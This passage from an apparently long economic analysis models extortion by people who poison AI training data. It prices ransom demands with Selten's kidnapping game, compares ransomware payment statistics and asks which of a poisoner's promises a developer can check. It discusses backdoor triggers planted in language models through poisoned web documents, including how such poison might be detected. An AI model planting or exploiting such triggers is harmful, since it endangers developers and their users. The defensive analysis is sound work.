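| The note includes a string that works | 90 | 792 | 10% |
| The string fails on the older checkpoint | 85.5 | 79.2 | 52% |
| The string is in the training data with the bad behaviour | 77 | 0.8 | 99% |

The calculation for the first two pieces of evidence multiplies the initial odds by how much more likely each piece is if the threat is real:

(1/99) × (0.90/0.08) × (0.95/0.10) ≈ 1.08

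If a string works on the current model but fails on the old checkpoint, the probability that the threat is real rises from 10% to only about 52% (odds of 1.08 to 1). If the string had worked on the old checkpoint too, the probability would have fallen to about 0.6%.

The probability that a given threat is real depends heavily on how common real threats are. The same two pieces of evidence would give a probability of about 10% if only 1 note in 1,000 were real, and 92% if 1 in 10 were. Nobody can estimate the share of real notes well, because there is no confirmed case.

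It is also doubtful that 90% of real attackers would include a trigger, since they would be giving away what they want to sell. Suppose only 20% did. A note with a working string would then have about a 2.5% chance of being real, or 19% if the string also failed on the older checkpoint. A note with no evidence would have a 0.9% chance, almost the same as before the developer opened it, compared with about 0.1% under the original assumption. A developer can therefore conclude less from a note without proof if real attackers tend to withhold their triggers.

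## How much could an extortionist charge?

An extortionist couldn't expect a developer to pay the full loss he threatens to cause, because the developer can bargain and may doubt that he has poisoned anything or that paying him would help. The economist Reinhard Selten's model of kidnapping, which Cartwright and colleagues adapted to ransomware, can be used to work out how much bargaining and doubt lower the price. In the example below, a criminal who threatens $2 million of damage could charge about $702,000 if the developer fully believed him, but only about $21,000 if it had serious doubts.

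### Selten's kidnapping game

The game has one criminal and one victim. The criminal decides whether to attack and, if he does, demands a sum D. The victim replies with an offer C, which can be anything from zero to the full demand. A low offer is risky, because the criminal may react by destroying the files without taking any money. The probability of this is:

a(1 − C/D)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. A victim that offers nothing loses the files with probability a, one that offers half the demand loses them with probability a/2, and one that offers all of it runs no risk at this stage. If the files survive, the criminal chooses whether to accept the offer and release them. Finally, the police catch him with probability q, and if they do, the victim gets its money back.

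W is the victim's loss if the criminal destroys the files. For a developer, W is its loss if the criminal carries out his threat, for example by selling the trigger to someone who means to use it. If the developer can repair the model in time, W is at most the cost of the cheapest repair.

The criminal's best demand is the largest one that the victim would still pay in full. To find it, suppose the victim considers offering 1% less than the demand. It would save that 1%. It would also add a × 1% to the chance that the criminal rejects the offer, in which case the victim keeps the whole ransom but loses W. Each dollar of ransom costs the victim only 1 − q dollars on average, because the police sometimes recover it. The victim therefore does better to pay in full as long as:

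aW ≥ (1 + a)(1 − q)D

Rearranging this gives the highest demand the victim would meet:

D* = (a/(1 + a)) × W/(1 − q)

Suppose the developer would lose $2 million, a is 0.5 and the police catch 5% of such criminals. Then:

D* = (0.5/1.5) × $2,000,000/0.95 ≈ $702,000

The criminal would earn less if he demanded more. If he demanded $1 million, the developer would do best to offer about $553,000 and accept a 22% chance that he refuses. After allowing for the chance of capture, his expected income would fall from about $667,000 to about $408,000. If he demanded more than about $2.1 million, the developer would offer nothing.

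In this formula, better policing raises the best demand, because a victim who might get the money back is willing to pay more. If the police never recover the ransom, q drops out of the formula and the best demand is $667,000. The two demands differ little as long as capture is unlikely.

### Why a reasonable criminal earns nothing

If a is zero, the criminal's best demand is zero, however large the victim's loss would be, because the victim knows that he would rather take $10 than destroy the files for nothing. To get more, he needs the victim to fear that haggling will make him destroy the files against his own interests, which Selten called irrational aggression. The criminal doesn't have to be irrational, since the price depends on the victim's estimate of a.

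A criminal who refuses to negotiate can charge more than the formula gives. Even when a = 1, its maximum, the formula gives him only half of W/(1 − q), because the victim can still lower its offer slightly at little risk. If any offer below the demand meant certain loss, the victim would pay up to W/(1 − q), which is $2.1 million in the example. A reviewer of the article by Cartwright and colleagues pointed out that criminals could program ransomware to destroy files at random when an offer is too low, though they knew of no case.

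A poisoner has more trouble convincing a developer that refusing to pay is dangerous. Ransomware criminals can delete the key, as threatened in the ENCFORGE note, but a poisoner can't destroy the model, and the backdoor does no harm until somebody uses it. If he is only threatening to poison future data, a developer might reasonably set *a* at 0.05, which would reduce the demand to about $100,000 even if the developer were sure he had the skill.

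### What doubt does to the price

Selten's game assumes that the kidnapper has a hostage. A developer usually can't be sure that an extortionist's threat is real, so this report extends the model beyond the article by Cartwright and colleagues. If the developer believes the threat is real with probability r, refusing puts rW at risk instead of W, and the best demand shrinks in proportion. In the earlier illustration, the developer's estimate was roughly 10% after receiving a string that works, which would reduce the best demand from $702,000 to about $70,000.

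The developer may also doubt that paying would solve the problem. Cartwright and colleagues cover this with a probability b that the victim pays and loses its files anyway because of a technical error. Ransomware criminals sometimes return the right key and some of the files still won't open. This multiplies the demand by 1 − b. With both doubts included, the formula is:

D = r × (1 − b) × (a/(1 + a)) × W/(1 − q)

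If payment fails 70% of the time, the demand drops from about $70,000 to about $21,000.

The article's displayed formula for the demand with error seems to have a fraction upside down, with (1 + a)/a instead of the a/(1 + a) used in the proof below it. The displayed version can't be correct, because with a at 0.5 and no errors, a victim would pay $6.3 million to avoid a $2 million loss.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of a, keeping the loss at $2 million and the chance of capture at 5%.

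| How dangerous refusal seems | Threat certainly real, payment always works | Threat 10% likely to be real | Payment also fails 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | $191,000 | $19,000 | $5,700 |
| a = 0.5 | $702,000 | $70,000 | $21,000 |
| a = 0.9 | $997,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Any shortfall means certain loss | $2,105,000 | $211,000 | $63,000 |

The right value of b depends on what the criminal is selling. A working trigger is quite useful to the developer, so b might be only 10%, which would make the demand in the main example about $63,000. A promise to leave future data alone doesn't bind other poisoners, so in that case even 70% may be too low. These values only account for the chance that what the criminal sells fails despite honest dealing. Deliberate cheating would lower the price further.

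A criminal wants victims to believe that a is high and b is low, so that refusing looks dangerous and paying looks safe. Cartwright and colleagues doubt that he can easily build such a reputation. A victim who complains online will probably say only that the criminals destroyed its files, not whether it had paid, haggled or refused. Future victims therefore can't tell whether the criminal is tough or incompetent.

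Proof would remove the developer's doubt, but it would also lower W by making the repair cheaper. A criminal who provides enough proof to raise r from 10% to nearly 100% may therefore reduce the loss from $2 million to a few days of an engineer's time. The $702,000 in the first column applies only if the developer is certain about the poison and still has no cheap way to deal with it.

The demand is proportional to W, so the same pessimistic assumptions also give limits for other victims. A small firm that would have to spend $500,000 rebuilding its model would pay at most about $5,300. A frontier laboratory with a worst-case retraining cost of $139 million would pay up to about $1.5 million. If either could fix the model with $20,000 of staff time, it would pay at most $211.

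### When the attack is worth making

Cartwright and colleagues also work out when a criminal should bother. Let X be what arrest and punishment would cost him, and G the cost of dealing with a victim who pays, such as helping it to recover its files. If he makes the best demand, his expected profit is:

(a/(1 + a)) × W − (1 − q)G − qX

He therefore attacks only if:

W ≥ (qX + (1 − q)G) × (1 + a)/a

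Suppose the criminal counts arrest as a loss of $1 million, each paying victim costs him $10,000 in time and expenses, and a and q are still 0.5 and 5%. If the developer fully believes him and expects payment to work, the crime is profitable whenever W is above about $179,000. Many developers could face a loss of that size. With the two doubts included, however, W would have to be about $6 million. If the doubts remained but the chance of capture were only 1%, the threshold would be about $2 million, and the criminal in the main example would roughly break even.

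The chance of capture could well be that low. Cartwright and colleagues observe that ransomware criminals are very unlikely to face punishment in any jurisdiction.

These thresholds leave out the cost of poisoning the data, which a genuine attacker pays in advance and loses if the poison never affects the model. A bluffer can send the same demand without that expense, so a price of $21,000 would be more profitable for a bluffer than for a genuine attacker.

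### Pricing a loss the criminal can't see

So far we have assumed that the criminal knows what the developer stands to lose. In practice he would have to guess, and many of his victims would refuse to pay because he had asked for too much.

That can still be his best policy. Suppose he contacts a group of firms that have the same poisoned open model. Nine in ten would lose $100,000 and the rest would lose $2 million, but he can't tell which are which. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they all believe him and expect payment to work. If he asks everyone for $35,000, they all pay. If he asks for $702,000, only one in ten pays, but he averages about $70,000 per firm, twice as much. Cartwright and colleagues show that when the gap between the two losses is wide enough, the high price is better if:

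pW_H > W_L

Here p is the share of victims with the larger loss, W_H is that loss, and W_L is the smaller loss. They also warn that haggling is a poor way for the criminal to find out which kind of victim he has. A firm with a lot to lose has an incentive to bargain as if it had little to lose.

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, extend this to a population of victims who all value their files differently. They treat the criminal as a monopolist selling the key. If he charges everyone the same price P, and the share of victims who would pay it is Q(P), his income per victim is P × Q(P), less the cost c of handling each payment. The best price satisfies:

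(P − c)/P = −1/η

The elasticity, η, is the percentage change in the number of payers when the price rises by 1%. If handling a payment costs almost nothing, the criminal should keep raising his price until a further 1% rise would lose him 1% of his payers. He doesn't need to know the whole demand curve. If 40% of victims would pay at $300 and 35% at $350, raising the price from $300 to $350 increases his income per victim from $120 to $122.50, so he should keep raising it.

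To get an idea of the curve, they surveyed 149 students, alumni and local residents at the University of Kent about the value of the files on their computers. The most profitable ransom was about £950, which only around 10% of people would pay. It would earn the criminal about £99 per victim, compared with about £60 from a ransom of £150, which more than 40% would pay. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from the compensation people said they would want for losing their files, which averaged £719. The amount people said they would pay to get their files back averaged only £103. But a criminal may be pricing well even though most of his victims refuse, and that general point doesn't depend on this survey.

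The criminal can earn still more through price discrimination, which means charging each victim according to what it is likely to pay. In the survey, separating people with valuable files from the rest, and charging the rest £100 to £200, would raise revenue by about a third. By 2018, a ransomware strain called GandCrab was already adjusting its demand to the types of file it found and the size of the victim's database.

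AI makes such estimates easier. Самусенко (2026) reports in *ИИ-вымогатели* that a ransomware group called TITAN advertises an AI tool that reads stolen documents, picks out the most embarrassing ones, looks for signs of tax evasion and then calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly afford. The group says the tool can process 700 gigabytes in under an hour. These are TITAN's own claims, passed on by researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, so the tool may be less accurate than the group suggests.

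Someone who poisons data through the open web gets none of this information, because he never enters the developer's systems. He can't see whether the developer kept clean checkpoints, how well it records the sources of its data, or how many customers would leave. These facts largely determine W. A dishonest employee or contractor might know some of them, and so might a thief who had also copied internal files.

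A poisoner also can't easily learn what to charge by trial and error. A ransomware gang with hundreds of victims can vary its price and compare the results, but there are only a few frontier laboratories. A poisoner would have more chances with small firms that use the same poisoned open model, but he would be selling them all the same trigger. The first buyer could pass it on to the others, or to the model's publisher, and nobody else would need to pay.

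### What ransomware victims pay now

Companies that help ransomware victims see much larger payments than $21,000. Among Coveware's clients, the median payment in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000 and the average was $1,025,278, according to the company's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. Because so few victims pay, the amounts vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The median among Coveware's clients in the second quarter was $150,000.

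Other sources count different victims and get different rates. The security company GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and just under 21% of those clients, about six, paid (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low by its count (The Record, *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). The median payment it traced was nearly $60,000, up from about $12,700 the year before (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). But in the latest survey by Sophos (2026), another security company, 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, about the same as in the previous few years.

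| Source of the figures | Period | Victims counted | Share that paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2026 | Its clients | Just over 20% | Median $400,000 |
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | Its clients who faced data theft alone | 15% | Median $150,000 (all clients) |
| GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | Clients in 29 negotiations | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
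| Chainalysis | 2025 | Ransomware victims worldwide | 28% | Median nearly $60,000 |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | Organisations with encrypted data | 48% | Not comparable |

The high figure from Sophos probably reflects who was in the survey. These organisations had all lost the use of some data, and a key might restore it. Coveware's clients include many who still have all their files and would be paying only for a promise. A developer with a poisoned model is in much the same position as those clients, so the payment rate for data theft alone is the more useful comparison. That rate was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware reports a slight rise since then, which it regards as normal variation. I expect a poisoner to do worse, because a data thief can prove his threat with a sample of the data.

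The gang CL0P shows how returns on data theft can decline. It specialises in finding a flaw in software that many companies use, stealing data from all of them at once, and sending each a separate demand. Someone might exploit a poisoned open model in the same way. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021. More than 100 organisations were affected, so CL0P probably made tens of millions of dollars, after reportedly obtaining a flaw that traded for a few hundred thousand. Victims at the time didn't really know how to assess what the gang had taken, and many saw payment as a practical way to end the matter. Later campaigns have been less effective, as the article's title indicates.

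The first developers to receive demands over poisoned data might be similarly confused. Few developers have dealt with such a threat, and early victims could overestimate both the danger and the value of paying. If so, the first extortionists would earn more than the formula predicts, and later ones would earn less as developers learned how to respond.

### Are extortionists earning less?

Criminals don't necessarily earn less when fewer victims pay. Their income per case is the share of victims who pay multiplied by the average payment. Among Coveware's clients, this was about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025, when 23% paid an average of $376,941. A year later, it was more than $200,000. In GuidePoint's cases, it fell over the same period from $120,000 to about $66,000. Both sets of cases are too small to settle the question, and a few large payments can change the result.

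Across the ransomware industry, income per claimed attack fell by roughly a third in 2025. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. The 2025 figure will probably rise to around $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments, but claimed attacks grew by 50%. The fall per real attack may be smaller, since gangs sometimes claim attacks they never made. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that the 2025 total was somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021.

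Official US figures peaked in 2023, when FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, counted 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments, up 77% from 2022. Its data come from reports that banks and other financial businesses must file, so they omit payments that none of these businesses noticed. Reported payments from 2022 to 2024 totaled more than $2.1 billion, nearly as much as in the previous nine years combined.

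Ransomware is still a large business, though criminals now have to attack more victims to make roughly the same money. A poisoner would find it hard to make up for low payment rates this way, because there are fewer possible victims and each attempt takes months.

The extortionist would also need victims with a lot to lose. Under the assumptions that produced the $21,000 demand, a developer would pay the $60,000 median that Chainalysis found only if it faced a loss of at least about $5.7 million, and Coveware's $400,000 only if it faced a loss of at least about $38 million. Losses that large are plausible for a frontier lab or a company that had sold a dangerous model to many customers, but they are well above a small firm's repair costs.

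### What a developer's wealth changes

In Selten's game, the victim's wealth only sets an upper limit on the ransom, so the largest AI developers are not ideal targets just because they have a lot of money. If B is the most the victim can raise, the best demand is the smaller of B and D*. A start-up that would pay $70,000 but can raise only $50,000 will get a demand for $50,000. A laboratory with billions of dollars and the same amount at stake would still pay no more than $70,000.

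Some evidence from ransomware fits this. In the third quarter of 2026, Coveware found that larger companies were less willing to pay multimillion-dollar demands when their systems were still running. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that several high-profile organisations rejected major demands that quarter, even as the number of victims reached a record. In the Sophos survey, local and state government was the sector most likely to pay, at 72%. These bodies are seldom rich, but they may struggle to operate without their systems.

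Law firms are a partial exception. Coveware attributes much of the jump in average payments in the second quarter of 2026 to a group called Silent Ransom, which stole confidential legal records and threatened to publish them. The victims were wealthy, but they also had unusually large losses to fear, because clients expect a law firm to keep their secrets. A developer whose customers use its model for medical or financial work is in a similar position, so a criminal could charge it more than most developers with the same revenue.

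A larger developer tends to have more to lose from a scandal because it has more customers, but it also has more ways to limit the damage. Which effect is stronger will vary, so an extortionist who bases his price on a company's valuation will often ask for too much or too little.

A rich developer might pay $21,000 to save time, as its lawyers could easily cost more. But the payment wouldn't save much time, because the developer would still have to check the model and test any fix. A developer known to be rich will also attract more opportunists. If most of them are bluffing, the developer has good reason to put the chance that any one threat is real below 10%. At 1%, the $21,000 demand in the example would fall to about $2,100.

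## What would a payment buy?

A developer that pays a poisoner may get information it can test, such as the trigger, or a promise, such as an assurance that no other poison remains. A ransomware victim who pays can try the decryption key the same day. Anyone who paid JADEPUFFER's first attacker would quickly have discovered that the attacker had never stored the key. A developer can't test a promise this way, so it has to judge whether the criminal would gain by breaking it.

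### When cheating pays

In Selten's game, the criminal can collect the ransom only by releasing the files. Cartwright and colleagues also studied a version in which he can take the money and destroy them anyway. Keeping his promise costs him G, the expense of dealing properly with the victim. The police catch him with probability q, and his punishment is X if he kept his word and Z if he didn't. If the victim pays C, he can expect to make:

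Honest: (1 − q)(C − G) − qX

Cheating: (1 − q)C − qZ

The ransom appears in both lines in the same way, so its size doesn't affect the choice. He cheats if:

G > q(Z − X)/(1 − q)

Suppose keeping his word would cost the criminal $10,000 and he has a 5% chance of being caught. Breaking his word would have to add at least $190,000 to his punishment to deter him from doing so. If the chance of being caught is 1%, it would have to add $990,000. Cartwright and colleagues expect the punishment to be about the same either way, in which case any saving is enough to make him cheat. A victim who works this out won't pay, and a criminal who knows that has no reason to attack.

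For a poisoner, G depends on what he has promised. Sending the trigger takes only an email. Keeping it secret afterwards means giving up whatever another buyer would have paid for it, and ending the poisoning means giving up all the money he could have made from later demands. He therefore gains most by breaking these last two promises, which are also the ones the developer is least able to check.

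### How reputation can keep a criminal honest

A criminal who expects more victims has another reason to keep his word. Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, model a criminal who attacks one victim after another, each of whom knows how earlier victims fared. If a single broken promise would end all trust in him, he does better to be honest when:

δ > c / (s(r − c) + c)

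r is the ransom, c is the cost of keeping the promise, and s is the share of victims who pay. The variable δ measures how much the extortionist values income from the next victim compared with the same income now, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).

In the article's example, returning the files costs 1% of their value to the victim who values them most. The article says δ then only has to exceed 0.02, but it seems to have left out the share of victims who pay. The general formula gives about 0.04. With either figure, almost any criminal planning another attack should return the files.

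The same formula gives very different answers for a poisoner's promises. Suppose he charges $21,000 and one developer in five pays. If handing over the trigger takes $100 of his time, δ has to exceed only about 0.02. But if somebody else would give him $10,000 for the trigger, he will keep it secret only if δ is above:

10,000 / (0.2 × 11,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.82

A criminal who isn't sure of finding another victim would probably fall short of that. The formula also assumes that the next victim will hear about the broken promise, which is unlikely if the criminal sold the trigger privately.

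Reputation works less well when victims have poor information. Cartwright and Cartwright show that if victims can't tell one gang from another, each gang does best to keep the money and return nothing, since its own conduct hardly affects what victims expect. If victims judge a gang by a long record of past cases, it can get away with cheating occasionally.

They also simulated a criminal with 1,000 victims. When returning files cost little and he valued future income as much as present income, he earned most by always returning them. When returning them cost ten times as much and he valued future income less, he usually earned most by never returning them, because victims took time to learn that he wouldn't. The first developers to face a poisoner would be in much the same position as the criminal's early victims, with no track record to consult.

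*Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* (Li and Liao, 2021) found that keeping a promise to a victim who pays is less profitable when the criminal can sell the stolen data. A criminal who can only publish the data for free has no reason to do so after payment, since he would earn nothing and lose his reputation, but one with a buyer may do better by cheating some of the victims who pay.

In one of their simulations, a criminal demanded 50 units from each of 30 victims and returned the files to half of those who paid. When he never sold the data of paying victims, 21 paid and his profit was 1,044.5 units, including what he got for the data of those who refused. When he had a 40% chance of selling a paying victim's data, only 17 paid, but his profit rose to 1,349.7, more than the 1,155 made by a criminal who kept every promise.

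Those figures assume that a buyer would pay as much for the data as the victim would lose from the sale, which overstates what the thief could earn. Few people would buy a trigger that makes a model write gibberish, but one that makes an AI agent run an attacker's program could be worth a lot, mainly until the developer blocks it. If the developer runs the model itself, the main danger is that the poisoner has already sold the trigger by the time the developer pays. If the developer has published the model for download, other people's copies remain vulnerable, so the poisoner can keep selling the trigger for as long as people use those copies.

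### Four promises

| Promise | What the developer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| To name the trigger | Whether the trigger works | That there isn't another one |
| To name the poisoned documents | Whether they are in its data and cause the misbehaviour | That the list is complete |
| To stop poisoning | Very little | That he has stopped |
| To stay silent | Only whether he has been caught talking | That he has told nobody and kept his notes safe |

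Of the things a poisoner can sell, the trigger is the easiest to check and probably the most useful, because the developer can use it to block or remove the backdoor. But a poisoner who has been paid for one trigger knows that the developer is willing to pay. He can then offer another, even if he never planted a second backdoor.

A list of poisoned documents is partly checkable. The developer can see whether the documents are in its data, then train two small models, one with them and one without. If the trigger works only in the model that saw the documents, they are real poison. This is cheap. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of text, the smallest standard set-up in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the computing comes to:

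6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Each model would take about 30 hours on one chip, which costs $60 at $2 an hour, or $120 for the pair. If neither model misbehaves, the documents might still affect the developer's full-sized model, because Hu and colleagues found that their smallest model was much less likely than their largest to learn a harmful command.

The test also can't show that the list is complete. If the full dataset has 6 trillion tokens, a random sample of 12 billion is 0.2% of it. If the list omitted 250 poisoned documents, the sample would contain an average of 0.5 of them. The developer could instead remove the listed documents and train the same small model on everything else, for about $30,000. If the trigger still worked, the list would be incomplete. But nobody has tested whether 250 documents mixed into that much clean text would affect a model this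 small, and the test would miss poison with a different trigger.

A promise to stop poisoning data is worth much less, because the developer can't reliably check whether the criminal has kept it. If it finds no new poison, he may have stopped, his latest attempt may have failed, or the developer may have missed it. Any new poison it does find could have come from activists or other criminals who are poisoning the same sources. The criminal therefore risks little by continuing, and a developer that suspects him can't warn others with much confidence.

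A payment could buy the criminal's silence about both the trigger and the incident itself. Once the developer has repaired every copy of the model, the trigger is nearly harmless, but news of the incident could still frighten customers. Paying also gives the criminal something new to reveal, since the developer may not want customers to know that it paid.

### Poison on the public web

Even a poisoner who kept his word couldn't take back what he had put on the open web. He could delete his own pages, but copies may remain in Common Crawl's archives, in datasets such as FineWeb, and on the computers of developers that have downloaded them.

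If he posted the poison on other people's websites, he may not be able to delete even the originals.

A developer that pays an extortionist to withdraw poisoned documents could still train on them a year later, after downloading an old web archive. A list of the documents would help, because the developer could search every new dataset for them. But an exact search would miss edited or translated copies, and the developer would have to keep checking for as long as it used old web data.

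The payment also does nothing for anyone else. Suppose ten developers have collected the same poisoned pages and one of them buys the list of those pages. The other nine still have the poison, as do small firms that build products on their models. Sharing the list would make the harm much smaller, but the poisoner would want the buyer to keep quiet, since each of the nine is another possible customer. The buyer might agree, because sharing would mean admitting that its own data was poisoned.

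### What happened to victims who paid for silence

The best evidence about unverifiable promises comes from data theft, and it is mostly discouraging. The ransomware group LockBit made the reputation argument in its ransom notes, telling victims that nobody would pay it in future if it failed to delete their data (quoted in Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare*, 2024).

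When police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. The US Department of Justice alleges that LockBit's developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, kept copies of stolen data that he and the hackers who carried out the attacks had promised to delete.

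LockBit had been operating for four years by then and was one of the best-known ransomware groups. By the reasoning in its ransom notes, it should have deleted the data. But victims could not tell whether it had, so keeping the data did not damage its reputation until the police broke in.

Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, paid $22 million in 2024 to a group called BlackCat, which promised to destroy stolen health records. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the affiliate who had given BlackCat access to the company's network then accused the group of cheating him out of his share. BlackCat shut down and kept the money it owed its affiliates. A month after the payment, another group, RansomHub, was threatening to release the same records, according to SecurityWeek's *Second Ransomware Group Extorting Change Healthcare*.

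BlackCat's promise depended on its control over everyone who had a copy. If four people know a secret, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all four do is about 66%. A poisoner who works alone poses less of this risk, since he may be the only person who knows the trigger.

PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, paid criminals to delete data stolen in December 2024. *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the company then told its customers it had observed the deletion and believed the data was gone. Watching someone delete a file doesn't show that no other copies exist. By May 2025, somebody was using what appeared to be the same data to demand money from individual school districts. PowerSchool said this might or might not be the original group, according to Education Week (2025). It also said it had known the criminals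 might not delete the data, despite the evidence they had given it.

Instructure, another education company, made a similar deal in May 2026. A group called ShinyHunters had stolen 3.65 terabytes of its data, affecting nearly 9,000 organisations that used its Canvas software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group also put extortion messages on the login pages of about 330 institutions.

Instructure announced an agreement under which it got the data back and received "shred logs" as confirmation that the other copies had been destroyed. It also said that nobody would extort its customers over the incident, according to TechRepublic's *Canvas Breach Hackers Reach Deal After Claiming 275M Records Stolen*. The company hasn't confirmed whether it paid. Help Net Security's *Instructure took a risky approach to recover stolen Canvas data* reports that the company conceded there is never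 complete certainty with cybercriminals. A log can list deleted files, but it can't show that nobody copied them first.

A criminal who means to keep a secret can also lose it. *Unnamed hackers steal stolen data from Icarus hackers* (Collins, 2026) reports that the second group in the Klue case stole the data from Icarus. In September 2026, ShinyHunters claimed to have hacked the data-theft gang CL0P, and experts warned that a leak could endanger CL0P's past victims (Kobie, 2026, *Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit*). A developer that pays for a poisoner's silence also depends on how well the poisoner protects his notes.

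These cases probably make criminals look less reliable than they are, because there is nothing to report when they keep a promise. In June 2025, a small US county paid about $1 million to a data-theft group called Kairos, after 28 days of negotiation that began with a demand for $3 million. SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026) reports the theft and the payment, but not whether Kairos deleted the files. If it did, the county may never be able to confirm it.

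Surveys could in principle correct for this, but they disagree. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports research by the security company Proofpoint in which 22% of British organisations that paid faced further extortion. Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands* cites a 2024 study by another security company, Cybereason, in which 78% of those who paid suffered a second ransomware attack. A second attack can come from an unrelated gang that found the same weakness, so it doesn't always mean somebody broke a promise. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

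The risk of repeat extortion should lower what a victim will pay the first time. If a victim always pays, and each payment of D has a probability z of leading to another demand of the same size, the victim's expected total is D/(1 − z). A developer willing to spend $21,000 in total should pay no more than about $16,400 the first time if z is 22%, or $10,500 if z is 50%. The Proofpoint figure may be too low for poisoning, because a poisoner can always claim to have planted another backdoor.

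### Why some criminals would deliver

Victims who pay for decryption keys have done somewhat better. According to Cartwright and Cartwright, CryptoLocker and CryptoWall both had a good reputation for returning files. The University of Calgary paid $20,000 and got its files back. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 survey in which about half of those who paid recovered their data, and Li and Liao put the figure at about 60% for 2019. Some of the failures may have been technical.

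A trigger is simpler to deliver than a decryption key, because it doesn't have to repair thousands of files.

An established ransomware gang might also sell triggers under its own name, which would save it from building a reputation from nothing. But Cartwright and Cartwright expect competitors to imitate a trusted brand, as the senders of the fake BianLian letters later did. A gang can also lose control of its own members, so a developer that trusts the brand may be dealing with someone who has already left the gang. *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* (Woollacott, October 2026) reported that a hacker called Azazel had set up his own leak site and failed to pay the ransomware group The Gentlemen its share of ransoms.

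Developers would probably pay in secret, so it might never become public that a poisoner had kept his promises. Professional negotiators could share what they had seen, but only after several cases. Even then, they would mostly know whether his triggers worked, not whether he had kept his other promises.

A payment could still make sense for a small firm that has no clean backup and would have to spend $75,000 to $500,000 rebuilding its model. If it could buy a working trigger for a few thousand dollars, it might be able to repair the model for much less. A list of the poisoned documents would be more useful to a firm that hadn't started training. In either case, the firm should decide what to pay as though the criminal's silence and his promise to stop were worth nothing.

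## Could removing the poison become a protection business?

A protection racket could earn far more than a single ransom because it collects from the same victims repeatedly. Someone who poisons the open web is poorly placed to run one, because they can't stop others from poisoning it too. A criminal inside a data supplier would be in a stronger position. A dishonest specialist could also charge a developer to remove the poison, which requires the developer's trust but no gang or territory. Ransomware victims have already trusted several such specialists.

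### Is protection a service or a levy?

In *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1971, reprinted 1976), Thomas Schelling, an economist who analysed threats, defined organised crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion. A typical victim is the illegal bookmaker. He can't complain to the police, he can't hide from a gang without also hiding from customers, and his income is regular enough for the gang to estimate. The gang needs a monopoly because a bookmaker who has handed over half his takings has much less left for the next collector.

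Schelling thought only some crimes suited a large organisation. In an extract that The Harvard Crimson printed, he compared crime with legal industry, where big firms dominate car-making but not machine tools.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta takes a different view in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993). He describes the Mafia as an industry that sells protection, much of it real, to people who can't rely on each other or the courts. A cattle breeder told him that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a third man to guarantee the sale. Gambetta adds that the guarantor has a reason to preserve some distrust, since nobody would pay him if buyers and sellers trusted each other.

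In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) called war making and state making protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy". He distinguished a racketeer, who both produces the danger and sells the shield against it, from a legitimate protector, who has little control over whether the danger appears.

In Konrad and Skaperdas's *Extortion* (1998), a model of gangs and shops, the worst harm is that extortion erodes and distorts useful business over many years. The gang is a rival to the state, and more police protection can make it more active, perhaps because it needs more force to collect the same money. Their 2006 model, *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, suggests that competition between protectors doesn't help their customers. Rival lords use up everything that shared protection would have saved, and people can end up worse off than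 with no state at all.

The disagreement is largely about whether the customer would still be in danger if the protector disappeared. He was buying a service if other people would then rob or cheat him, and paying a levy if the danger would disappear too. A gang can sell a service and collect a levy at once, by keeping burglars out of a shop and breaking the windows of shopkeepers who don't pay. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, treats gangs as suppliers of protection where the state fails to provide it. That supports Gambetta, though people who lack police protection may still have had no choice about accepting a gang's.

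AI developers have some use for a guarantor, because they can't read all the data they buy and have to trust the seller. But they also have contracts, courts, the police and honest security firms. A gang could offer them little except an end to its own attacks, so paying it would amount to paying a levy.

### What a racket needs

| Requirement | Neighbourhood gang | Poisoner on the open web | Criminal inside a data supplier |
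|---|---|---|---|
| Control over other attackers | Drives rivals off its streets | None, since anyone can publish text | Some, but only over that supplier's data |
| Regular contact | Weekly collections | Occasional anonymous messages | Deliveries and invoices |
| Knowledge of the victim | Can see the customers and the stock | Sees what the developer makes public | Knows the orders, prices and complaints |
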